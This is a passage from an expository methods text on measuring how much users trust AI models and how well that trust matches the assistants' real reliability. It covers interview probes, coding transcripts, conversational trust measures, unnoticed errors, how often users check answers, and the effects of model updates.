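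Leaving all the probes until the end would keep them from influencing any of the ratings, but the delay can affect how people answer the probes. In another experiment, Hadler (2025), in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, found that people who answered open probes later took longer to recall the original question and relied more on cues from the questions in between. A respondent who is asked at the end what "trust" meant to them might mention privacy because a question after the trust rating brought it up.

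To find out how much a probe changes trust, researchers need a control group that doesn't get it. In the experiment behind *How Much is a Box?*, researchers randomly assigned 22,306 people on a German salary comparison site to a survey with no probe, one on the same page or one on the next page. They wanted to know how much cooperation a probe costs, but the same approach would work for trust. In this invented example, users estimate how many of an assistant's citations are correct:

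| Group | First estimate | What happens next | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Probes about citations | 70% |
| B | 80% | Questions about their job | 78% |
| C | Not asked | Probes about citations | 66% |

Estimates fell by 10 points in group A and by 2 in group B, so the probes account for a drop of 8 points. Group C is a check on whether giving a first estimate limited the drop. People like to be consistent, and those who had already given an estimate gave final ones 4 points higher than those who hadn't.

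If the actual figure is 60%, the probes brought average trust closer to it, but not necessarily each person's trust. Suppose half of the users started at 100% and half at 60%. A probe that lowered everyone's trust by 8 points would bring the first half closer to 60% and move the second half further away, and the mean absolute gap would stay at 20 points. Researchers should therefore compare individual gaps before and after the probe as well as average trust.

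### Answers meant to please

People also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias when the aim is to look good. In the German post-election survey, 15.2% of respondents said they hadn't voted, compared with a true figure of 28.5% for the electorate. Some of the difference may come from non-voters declining to take part, since the response rate was only 27.6%, but some who did take part probably hid from the interviewer that they hadn't voted.

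With AI assistants, it is harder to predict which answer people will think looks good. An employee may exaggerate their trust to a manager who has just bought the assistant, while a student may tell a lecturer that they check everything. Behr et al. (2012), in *Asking probing questions in web surveys*, point out that written probes let people answer anonymously and without feeling pressured.

Answers may also be biased if the assistant under study conducts the interview. In experiments that Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported in 1999, people who had worked with a computer evaluated it more favourably when that computer asked the questions than when a different computer or a paper form did. But when Evelien Heyselaar repeated an early experiment of this kind with desktop computers in 2023, she did not find the effect. She suggests that people may treat machines politely only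 while the technology is new. Assistants are newer than desktop computers and hold conversations, so her result may not apply to them.

Politeness isn't the only concern. An interview with the assistant is also a fresh experience of it, and attentive questions could raise a user's trust in its citations, although asking good questions and finding real sources are different skills. Some users may also suspect that the company behind the assistant will read their answers. (Whether AI-led interviews produce good data in general is a separate matter.)

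Researchers could test for these effects by randomly assigning users to an interview by the assistant, an interview by a different model, or a plain web form with the same opening questions. Everyone would then give another estimate on an anonymous form run by the researchers. If users interviewed by the assistant report higher trust during the interview but not on the form, they were probably being polite or cautious. If their estimates are still higher on the form, the interview has probably changed what they believe.

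## Turning interviews into trust scores

The gap formulas use numbers, but an interview produces a transcript. Many researchers who interview users about trust never convert the transcripts into numbers. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), for example, had students rate their trust on a five-point scale and used interviews only to explain the ratings. Scoring an interview requires a rule for turning remarks into numbers, and different reasonable rules give different scores.

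### From remarks to a number

Suppose the policy analyst makes four remarks about her assistant. The researcher has a coding scheme, a set of written rules for sorting answers, which gives +1 to a remark that expresses trust and −1 to one that expresses distrust:

| Remark | Task | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust it for most things" | General | +1 |
| "I barely look at the summaries any more" | Summaries | +1 |
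| "It made up a citation once" | Citations | −1 |
| "So I always check those" | Citations | −1 |

The average of the four remarks is 0. If the researcher averages within each task first, the analyst's task scores are +1, +1 and −1, which average +0.33. If the interviewer then asks more about citations and the analyst makes two more complaints about them, the average across remarks drops to −0.33, although her attitude is the same, while the average across tasks stays at +0.33. A score based on counting remarks therefore depends partly on what the interviewer chose to ask about.

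The second and fourth remarks also describe what she does, which is reliance. If the researcher codes checking as distrust and then studies whether trust predicts checking, the coding itself will make the two related. A better scheme would code trust and reliance separately.

None of these codes is a percentage, and a coder who guessed a percentage would be recording their own estimate of what the analyst believes. To get *b*(*d*) from an interview, the interviewer still has to ask the analyst how many of 100 citations she expects to be correct. Her answer needs no coding, and the rest of the transcript can help explain it.

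### Agreement between coders

Researchers usually check a coding scheme by having two people apply it to the same answers independently. The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 answers is about the assistant, and each says yes to 95 of them. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is only 0.37.

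In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two coders rated 395 answers from interviews with students on scales from 1 to 5. They gave the same relevance rating 93% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was just 0.37 because almost every answer got a 5. They gave the same specificity rating only 53% of the time, but alpha was higher, at 0.65. The specificity ratings varied more, and the coders were within one point of each other on 94% of answers. Even so, 0.65 is slightly below the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions.

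Two coders scoring trust interviews can agree almost perfectly without being able to tell one user's trust from another's. This could easily happen if nearly every user says that the assistant is pretty good but needs watching, because both coders can then give nearly everyone a 4. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the scores are valid, since two coders who both treat checking the assistant's answers as distrust will make the same mistake.

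### Coding with language models

Large interview studies produce too much text to code entirely by hand. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews about migration with 571 people in Germany. A language model divided the transcripts into 16,034 pieces and proposed a topic and a type of argument for each. Trained researchers then checked these labels against a codebook.

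Respondents can also check the codes themselves. In an experiment on 1,800 people in the US, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, had a chatbot sort some people's answers into categories during the survey and ask whether it had understood them correctly. People said yes to between 92% and 96% of its codes, depending on the question. Human coders who read a sample of the answers later were less impressed:

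| Question | Respondents accepted the code | Human coders agreed with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Reason for that view | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Preferred news source | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

Respondents should know what they meant better than a stranger does, so some of the difference could be coder error. But Barari and colleagues think much of it is acquiescence. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. Respondents will probably also say yes too often to a chatbot that asks, "So you trust the assistant a fair amount?"

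Language models also don't always give the same transcript the same score. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models score customers' emotions, engagement and other states from call-centre conversations, four times each. Only 31 of 213 measures met their criteria for consistency. Averaging several runs helps: by the formula for Cronbach's alpha, with runs in place of questionnaire items, if single runs have a consistency of .50, the average of four has a consistency of .80. But averaging reduces only random error. A model that takes "pretty good" as high praise when the speaker meant it as faint praise may do so in all four runs.

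Updating the scoring model can make its scores more or less consistent. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash, average single-run consistency rose from .67 to .99 for measures of user engagement but fell from .98 to .85 for measures related to personalisation. A researcher who tracks users' trust for a year should keep the same scoring model, or rescore the old transcripts when it changes, because a new model could change the scores even if users' trust stayed the same.

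### Predicting scale scores from text

Instead of writing a coding scheme, researchers can train a model to predict people's scores on an existing scale from their answers. In the best-known demonstration, *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (2022), Kjell, Sikström and colleagues asked 608 people to describe how satisfied they were with life and how much harmony they felt in it, then to fill in a standard scale for each. The researchers used BERT to turn the descriptions into numbers, and found the combination of those numbers that best predicted the scale scores. Predicted and actual scores correlated at .85 for harmony and .80 for satisfaction.

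These correlations are close to the highest possible. Random error limits how strongly a scale can correlate with any other measure, and in theory the limit is the square root of the scale's reliability. Earlier studies that gave people the harmony scale twice found a reliability of .71 to .77, which implies a limit of about .84 to .88.

However, the model was much worse at telling harmony from satisfaction. People's actual scores on the two scales correlated at .85, but their predicted scores correlated at .96. When the researchers trained the model to predict the difference between the two scores, its predictions correlated only .34 with the actual difference. Its predictions seem to reflect mostly general contentment. A model trained to predict trust in an assistant could similarly measure how much people like the assistant, and still predict trust scores well because people who like an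 assistant tend to trust it.

In newer studies, language models hold the conversation as well as score it. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, for example, uses this approach to screen people for depression. It is still unclear what the scores mean. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a model may predict a score without measuring the intended construct, and that this is especially risky in mental health.

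### A conversational measure of trust

The closest work to a direct test for trust began with *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust*, in which Li, Alsaid and colleagues (2020) proposed that an AI agent could measure trust by talking to its user. They objected that filling in a scale interrupts what the person is doing, and that a statement such as "the system is suspicious" may influence the answer. Their agent would start with a broad question. If the user said "I don't really like it", the agent would ask why, then ask what they thought of "system performance", a neutral phrase.

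They planned to find neutral phrases like this by using a computer to group the words in existing trust scales by meaning, then looking for a broader term to cover each group. Jian and colleagues had built their scale in much the same way, so the conversation would be based on the same definition of trust as the scales. Li and colleagues left the scoring for later.

*Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023) describes the experiment that followed. *Human Factors* accepted a paper on it the same year. Twenty-four participants with some technical background each did 12 tasks running a simulated space station's carbon dioxide removal system. An agent called Bucky recommended which procedure to use. Its recommendations were 100% correct in half of the tasks and 20% correct in the other half.

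After each task, Bucky asked six questions and participants answered aloud. They had to describe their experience of choosing a procedure, explain why they felt that way, assess Bucky's performance, say which procedure they had picked, explain their strategy, and suggest how Bucky could be more helpful. None of the questions mentioned trust. Participants then filled in the 12-statement Jian scale. They gave the reliable Bucky an average of 5.78 out of 7 and the unreliable one 4.37.

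Li then trained eight kinds of statistical model to predict these ratings from people's words, their voices, or both. The word measures included the length of an answer and how positive it was, counting "not good" as negative. The voice measures included pitch and resonance. Li tested each model on people whose answers had not been used to train it.

| Input | Share of variation in trust ratings explained by the best model (adjusted R²) |
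|---|---|
| Words | 0.37 |
| Voice | 0.41 |
| Words and voice | 0.71 |

With words and voice together, the typical error was 0.56 standard deviations, or roughly three quarters of a point on the seven-point scale. That is a strong result for answers that averaged 38 characters. It suggests that an agent could roughly track its user's trust while the user is busy, which was the aim of the research.

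This experiment used the scale as its target, so it doesn't show that conversation measures trust better than the scale. Suppose a participant ticks 5 but talks about Bucky like someone whose trust is a 3. A model that predicts 3 from her words would be counted as off by two points, even if it were right about her. The best possible model would reproduce the participants' ratings exactly, including the effects of any habit of agreeing or avoiding the ends of the scale. To show that conversation is better, researchers would need to test which method better predicts something outside both, such as whether the participant accepts Bucky's next recommendation.

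The models may also have learned something simpler than trust. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the version of Bucky a person had used would alone explain about 26% of the variation in ratings, compared with 37% for the best model based on words. A good part of that 37% could come from people sounding annoyed when Bucky had just been wrong. The most important measure in the combined model was how positive people's words were, and one of Li's explanations for the voice results is that trusting people may have been smiling as they spoke.

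The analysis of words also excluded more than half of the recordings. Li dropped answers about which procedure participants had picked and answers without a word from a sentiment dictionary, which left 810 of 1,806. An answer like "I compared it with the manual" would have told an interviewer something about the person's trust, but it might have been dropped because none of its words were in the dictionary.

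Participants gave an average trust score of 4.37, above the midpoint of the scale, to an agent that was wrong four times in five. This may well be overtrust, but scores on the Jian scale don't translate into percentages of correct answers. People also differed widely, with some keeping a steady level of trust in the unreliable Bucky while others lost it abruptly. They were at least learning, since trust rose by about 0.24 points with the reliable version and fell by about 0.56 with the unreliable one from the first round of tasks to the second.

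Li knew exactly how reliable each version of Bucky was, which is rare in research on trust. But participants were not asked, in the conversation or on the scale, what percentage of Bucky's recommendations they expected to be correct, so nobody can calculate the gap between expected and actual reliability.

Researchers can avoid training a measure on questionnaire ratings by changing how much people trust an agent and checking whether their speech changes too. *Trust-UBA* (2020) led speakers of Argentine Spanish to have more or less trust in a conversational agent's skills, and preliminary results showed differences in how the groups spoke. A measure trained on such recordings wouldn't inherit a questionnaire's errors, but it could still pick up irritation instead of trust.

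### What AI interviewers add

Bucky asked fixed questions with slight variations. Language models can choose follow-up questions based on what a person has just said, so they can probe thousands of people.

In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, one group got ordinary survey questions, while another got a chatbot that could ask one follow-up after each open question, usually for more detail. Follow-ups made answers to the opinion questions more specific and more likely to include an explanation. They didn't make answers more relevant or complete, and the extra words were mostly ones other respondents also used. The chatbot survey took six minutes on average instead of three, and the first follow-up made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to drop out.

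Guven and colleagues compared AI interviewers with human ones. They randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed over text chat by either a small language model or one of two trained but non-expert people. The interviews were about asking for help with their studies.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Total text from the student (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
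| Text per answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI interviewer got 65% more text because it asked more questions, taking about 3 seconds to come up with each one compared with 39 for the humans. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity. It also provides little evidence about expert interviewers or face-to-face interviews. The skipped questions are a concern for trust research because people may skip the ones about mistakes they failed to catch.

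The interviews by Wuttke and colleagues show that groups with similar scale scores can differ in what they talk about. Supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, were fairly close on an 11-point scale of attitudes to immigration, at 5.2 and about 6.5. But social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. Two groups of AI users with similar trust scores might likewise have different reasons for them, with one worrying about made-up citations and the other about privacy. Wuttke and colleagues still recommend standard scales for comparing how strongly groups feel.

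Their study also shows some practical difficulties. They randomly assigned 1,039 people but could analyse only 571. For about a quarter of respondents, they couldn't match the interview to the survey because people had to type an ID number by hand. Others quit, especially when they had to speak rather than type. Many of those who finished liked the interview but would still prefer an ordinary survey next time. Before the study, the researchers tried switching the interviewer from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5, but GPT-5 asked so many follow-up questions with their existing instructions that they switched back.

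These interviewers ran on models well behind the best ones by late 2026, so current models may ask better questions. That would not show whether the answers can be turned into valid scores.

### Richer answers and better scores

In *Beyond rating scales*, Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz (2023) asked 100 people how they were feeling, first with an open question and then with 20 rating items. By a measure of how varied the responses were, the open answers contained 4.8 times as much information as the ratings. But they point out that the extra information may be unrelated to what a psychologist wants to measure. If the analyst spends five minutes describing a dispute with her publisher about an invented citation, she adds a lot of detail to the transcript but may not make her estimate of the assistant's accuracy any clearer.

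More text doesn't always give better predictions either. In the 2022 well-being study, people also described their harmony in life in about ten separate words. A model predicted their scores on the harmony scale slightly better from those words (a correlation of .79) than from written descriptions averaging 69 words (.74).

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked ten main questions about subjects such as their values and how they cope with problems, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict those answers from different parts of the interview.

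| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The ten main answers | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

An hour of interviewing made almost no difference, and the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Tailored follow-ups were no better than fixed ones (40.2% versus 39.4% for the 26 people who answered both kinds).

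The transcripts mostly lacked the information. For the multiple-choice questions, a different language model looked for the cause of each wrong prediction, and in 85% of cases it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives, so a more capable predictor probably would not have done much better. The interviews did contain information about personality. With the follow-ups, GPT-5 named the person's Myers-Briggs type within two guesses 54% of the time, up from 33% without them.

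The interviews didn't cover the dilemmas, which weren't about trust in AI, so an interview focused on one assistant and one task might do much better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a long conversation about someone's general attitude to AI will show whether she would check a particular citation. Su and colleagues recommend questions that closely resemble the decisions of interest and ask about past behaviour rather than ideals. They haven't yet shown that this works, and their fixed follow-ups, which were already a step in that direction, didn't improve the predictions.

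### How many interviews are enough

AI-led interviews have a clear advantage in numbers. If a researcher interviews a random sample of *n* users and a share *p* of them mention made-up citations, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a share of 50%, this gives:

| Interviews | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 571 | ±4 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |

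A researcher can use 30 interviews to find out that some users worry about citations, but not to determine whether a third or two thirds of them do. If 10% of users share a view and would mention it when interviewed, the chance of hearing it at least once in 30 interviews is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

Estimating an average takes fewer people than estimating a share of users. Suppose users estimate how many of 100 citations are correct, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 20. The margin of error for the average is then about 7 points with 30 interviews and just over 1 point with 1,000. Thirty interviews could detect average overtrust of 20 points, but not of 5.

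More interviews don't reduce coding errors. Suppose half of users mention made-up citations, but an automatic coder catches only 71% of relevant answers, as Landesvatter and Bauer's did, and never raises a false alarm. The researcher would then find a share of about 35.5%. With 1,000 interviews, the margin of error is plus or minus 3 points, so the result would look precise despite being more than 14 points too low. The researcher can estimate how many answers the automatic coder misses by also coding a few hundred randomly chosen interviews by hand. Dividing 35.5% by 0.71 then gives the true 50%, although the 71% is itself an estimate and adds some uncertainty.

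## What users can know about an assistant's reliability

Good questions and careful coding of the answers can establish what a user believes about an assistant. That belief may still be wrong, and the user may have no way to tell, because they may not have noticed some of the assistant's mistakes.

### Errors that nobody notices

For example, a policy analyst might get 200 answers from her assistant, of which 40 (20%) are wrong. If she notices one error in four, she knows of 10, and as far as she can tell, the other 190 answers are right.

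If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *k* is the share of those errors that the user notices, then:

- perceived reliability = 1 − *e* × *k*
- actual reliability = 1 − *e*
- overtrust = *e* × (1 − *k*)

The analyst perceives the assistant as 95% reliable (1 − 0.20 × 0.25), but its actual reliability is 80%. Even a perfect interview or a perfect scale would correctly record the 95% without revealing the 15 points of overtrust.

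Very different assistants could have given her the same impression:

| Answers that are wrong | Errors she notices | Perceived reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 1 in 4 | 95% | 80% |
| 50% | 1 in 10 | 95% | 50% |

Unnoticed errors can also lead a user to misjudge which tasks an assistant does more reliably. Suppose 10% of the citations an assistant gives another user are wrong, and he notices 80% of those errors because a paper that doesn't exist is easy to spot. The assistant's summaries are wrong 20% of the time, but he notices only a quarter of those errors. He will think that 92% of the citations and 95% of the summaries are right, and trust the summaries more.

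Some experiments give an idea of how large *k* is. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), people with a standard chatbot noticed about half of the flawed passages they evaluated and correctly identified what was wrong in 38%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers planted, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest.

The experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings, which the formula above leaves out. With their rates of hits and false alarms, an assistant that is right 80% of the time would seem right 83% of the time, because the false alarms nearly offset the missed errors. One that is right 95% of the time would seem right only 88% of the time. So people who wrongly reject some correct answers can undertrust a very good assistant.

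Participants in both studies were evaluating the material, so they may have noticed more errors than someone who just wants to finish a briefing would. Everyday users sometimes discover errors later, for instance when code fails to run.

### What users go by

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people thought an AI was less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. That judgment would make sense for a human colleague, but assistants can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at tasks they find hard.

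Researchers who study how people learn about an AI often tell participants after every trial whether the AI was right, as in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). Everyday users seldom get this feedback. Even someone who learned perfectly from every error they noticed would end up at 95%, like the analyst.

The errors people notice depend on what they know. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students about hallucinations (plausible but false statements). Nearly a quarter of the comments about kinds of error concerned wrong or invented sources, and most of the subjects students mentioned were in or near their own field. Shoufan and Esmaeil think this probably reflects which errors students can detect rather than which are most common. Checking whether a paper exists takes less expertise than finding a flaw in an argument.

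People don't always use the relevant knowledge they have. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users examined data analyses by an AI. Most failed to notice that it had ignored seasonality, a basic point in marketing, when analysing peak sales, and all missed some safety-critical flaws.

Beginners' ratings of an AI's outputs need careful reading because they reflect only the errors beginners notice. Novice software engineering students in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) rated 82.2% of an AI's outputs as perfect and only five of 962 as major hallucinations. The outputs may have been that good, or the students may have missed errors.

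When people can't judge an answer, its presentation can sway them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people in the US a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, maths or medicine, in some cases with a confidence rating or sources. These additions slightly changed how people first saw the chatbot, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found in an experiment that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis.

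Users also have general ideas about where an assistant's answers come from. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), one survey respondent trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet". In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, students rated ChatGPT's reputation at 3.5 out of 5, but these ratings did not significantly predict their trust, whereas its perceived competence and usability did.

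*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which uses controlled simulations, suggests that users form one overall impression of an assistant instead of a separate one for each task. Someone impressed by its writing may then expect its factual claims to be just as good.

### Trust that depends on the situation

Many users say they trust an assistant more in some situations than others. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) collected such accounts from 192 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Their online survey, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025, had 11 open and four multiple-choice questions about experiences with ChatGPT. One researcher sorted the answers into categories and another checked the result.

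Five people had never used such a tool. Of the other 187, 68% had noticed hallucinations, 18% had not and 14% were unsure. Hallucinations had not changed their trust, said 49%, while 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. The researchers found support for five influences on trust that earlier work had proposed: expectations, past experience, knowledge of the subject, perceived risk and the stakes. They added a sixth, intuition, meaning quick judgments about whether an answer seems plausible.

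Ryser and colleagues consider these accounts consistent with calibrated trust. The accounts show that trust varied, but the study didn't measure how often ChatGPT was right for any of these people, so it can't show whether their trust varied with reliability. One participant trusted the information 100% when a mistake would be harmless and 70% to 80% when it had to be correct, but needing an answer for an essay doesn't make it less accurate. It makes sense to check more when more is at stake, but someone who does this can still be badly wrong about how often the assistant errs.

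Intuition is hard to assess from people's own accounts. Someone whose intuition catches only clumsy errors will remember catching them but never learn about the errors it missed. The researchers recommend using intuition, particularly when people can't verify an answer, but warn that it can create unwarranted confidence. They also acknowledge that misplaced trust may persist when hallucinations go undetected. One participant said of hallucinations, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

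The survey also changed some people's trust. It included an example of a hallucination, and one participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Some of the 31% who reported a large loss of trust therefore probably lost it while filling in the survey.

### How often users check

Checking answers is the obvious way to find more errors, but surveys disagree about how many people do it:

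| Survey | Respondents | Always check | Never check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues, December 2024 to January 2025 | 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | 38% | 11% |
| Warren and colleagues, May 2025 | 1,000 US users | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Kelley and colleagues, May 2025 | 890 people in the US | 13% | 18% |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. Kelley and colleagues asked an open question about whether, why and how people check. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, including discussing the topic with a friend, so almost everyone could report taking at least one. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that 68% of participants chose factual content when asked "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?", a question that presupposes people always verify something.

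Other surveys suggest much less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The security company F-Secure (2026) surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK, and 35.5% of users said they rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident.

People may also describe their habits wrongly. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said that they always verified answers, but also that they accepted the assistant's summaries without checking them. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while they answered six questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Some people always checked and others never did. The decision depended mainly on the views they already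 held, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer in front of them. (They knew about the extension, which may have made them check more than usual.)

Companies can search chat logs for signs that users check an assistant's answers, but the logs are incomplete. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude was producing output such as a document or an app. This could mean that polished work discourages checking, but Anthropic notes that users may have tested the app or checked the facts elsewhere.

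What users learn about an assistant's reliability also depends on which answers they check. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Kelley and colleagues warn that these users may skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot. Checks prompted by suspicion mostly confirm errors the user already half suspected, so they do little to correct an overestimate of the assistant's reliability.

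Trust can then lead users to check less and miss more errors, which raises their trust further. Some respondents said they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results. Suppose an assistant's accuracy stays at 80%, and a user who checks a lot notices half of its errors. It will seem to her to be right 90% of the time. If she checks less and notices only a quarter, it will seem to have improved to 95%, and if she notices one in ten, to 98%. A trust scale would show her trust rising with experience, which might be mistaken for learning.

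In Warren and colleagues' survey, 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate an assistant's accuracy, and 44.7% were quite or extremely confident. 19% also said they had received no inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. Some of them may have been lucky or asked easy questions, and others may have missed errors.

### Looking for problems on purpose

Even people who try to find an assistant's faults can end up trusting it more. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The participants had 551 conversations with it and flagged any problems they saw.

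According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated their trick questions as a personal audit of the chatbot and took a clean result as a sign of reliability. They also took a professional tone, fast replies and citations as good signs. Participants often failed to find the problems they expected, and on average they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any. Those who trusted it more at the start were also less likely to flag problems.

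Noticing no errors in a chatbot's answers is only weak evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a user notices a quarter of all errors. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, the chance that she notices no errors in ten answers is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, the chance is 88%. She is therefore only about one and a half times as likely to notice no errors with the much better chatbot.

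The increase in trust may have been justified, because some participants may have started out too sceptical. The study covered bias and other problems as well as factual errors, so there was no single percentage to compare participants' views against. It shows that trust can rise after a test that finds problems, which would be unexpected if people were simply counting errors. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that participants judged trustworthiness largely by how well the chatbot performed and how useful it was.

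### What probes can and cannot add

An interviewer can ask the analyst where her 95% comes from:

| Probe | What it can add | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which mistakes have you seen? | The errors she noticed and remembers | The errors she missed |
| How many answers did you check, and how did you choose them? | How much evidence she has, and whether it is typical | Whether the unchecked answers were right |
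| In which subjects could you tell if an answer was wrong? | Where she is more likely to notice errors | What share of errors she actually notices |

The second probe can be particularly useful. Suppose the analyst thoroughly checked 20 of the assistant's 200 answers and found four errors, then stumbled on six more among the other 180. She believes 95% of the answers were right, but her checks suggest 80%. If she chose the 20 at random, the interviewer has learned that her evidence contradicts her belief, although with so few checks the margin of error is about 18 points. If she checked only answers that looked suspicious, four errors in 20 would probably exaggerate the problem.

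Without such checks, no probe can reveal the 30 errors she missed. She also cannot report her detection rate, because she does not know how many errors she missed. A user who notices every error made by an assistant that is right 95% of the time could give the same answers as the analyst, and just as sincerely believe that she would notice most mistakes.

Probes can sometimes help people notice signs that an assistant may be unreliable. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), researchers interviewed people who had used a chatbot for advice on how to vote. Nobody recalled a specific falsehood, and they had taken the chatbot's recommendations at face value. Once reminded that the chatbot could be inaccurate, they noticed warning signs, such as how it had echoed their opinions.

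People can judge an assistant's reliability better with its answers in front of them than from memory. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged an AI's answers to questions about papers they had written. All ten noticed that answers were incomplete, but a list of error types seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and citation errors. The scientists were experts on the exact subject, so most users would probably need more help. A list can also suggest errors that aren't there, as leading probes do in cognitive interviews.

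### When the assistant changes

An accurate belief about an assistant's reliability can become wrong within months because the company has updated the model. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions in their experiment that earlier models had answered badly, but current models got most of them right, so they had to write harder ones. A user who gave up on an assistant after it failed such questions might now undertrust it. The surveys from late 2024 and 2025 are also limited because respondents were describing models that companies have since replaced.

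Undertrust can last a long time. Suppose the analyst correctly believes that 60% of her assistant's citations are accurate, and an update raises the figure to 90%. She now undertrusts it by 30 percentage points without having changed her mind. She will gradually notice the improvement if she still asks for citations and checks them, but not if she has stopped asking for them.

Updates can also make an assistant worse at some tasks. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept their trust after an update reduced performance. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) suggests this may be partly because people assume the newest version must be better. It also describes how an update can make people and an AI perform worse together until the users adjust.

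Users notice some changes between versions of an assistant. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer had used. Ratings rose and fell between releases, and reviewers often compared new versions with old ones. But many of the complaints were about obvious things such as adverts, login problems and content filters, which are easier to notice than a change in how often the assistant gets facts wrong.

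Better models may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to notice. If an update cuts the error rate of the analyst's assistant from 20% to 10%, but she now notices only one error in ten instead of one in four, her perceived reliability for the assistant rises from 95% to 99%. Her overtrust falls from 15 points to 9, but she has less reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

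## Comparing stated trust and behaviour with measured reliability

Users can't report the errors they missed, so researchers have to identify those errors another way. They can set the assistant's error rate, grade a sample of the answers a user has already received, or test the assistant on tasks like the user's.

### How often the assistant is right

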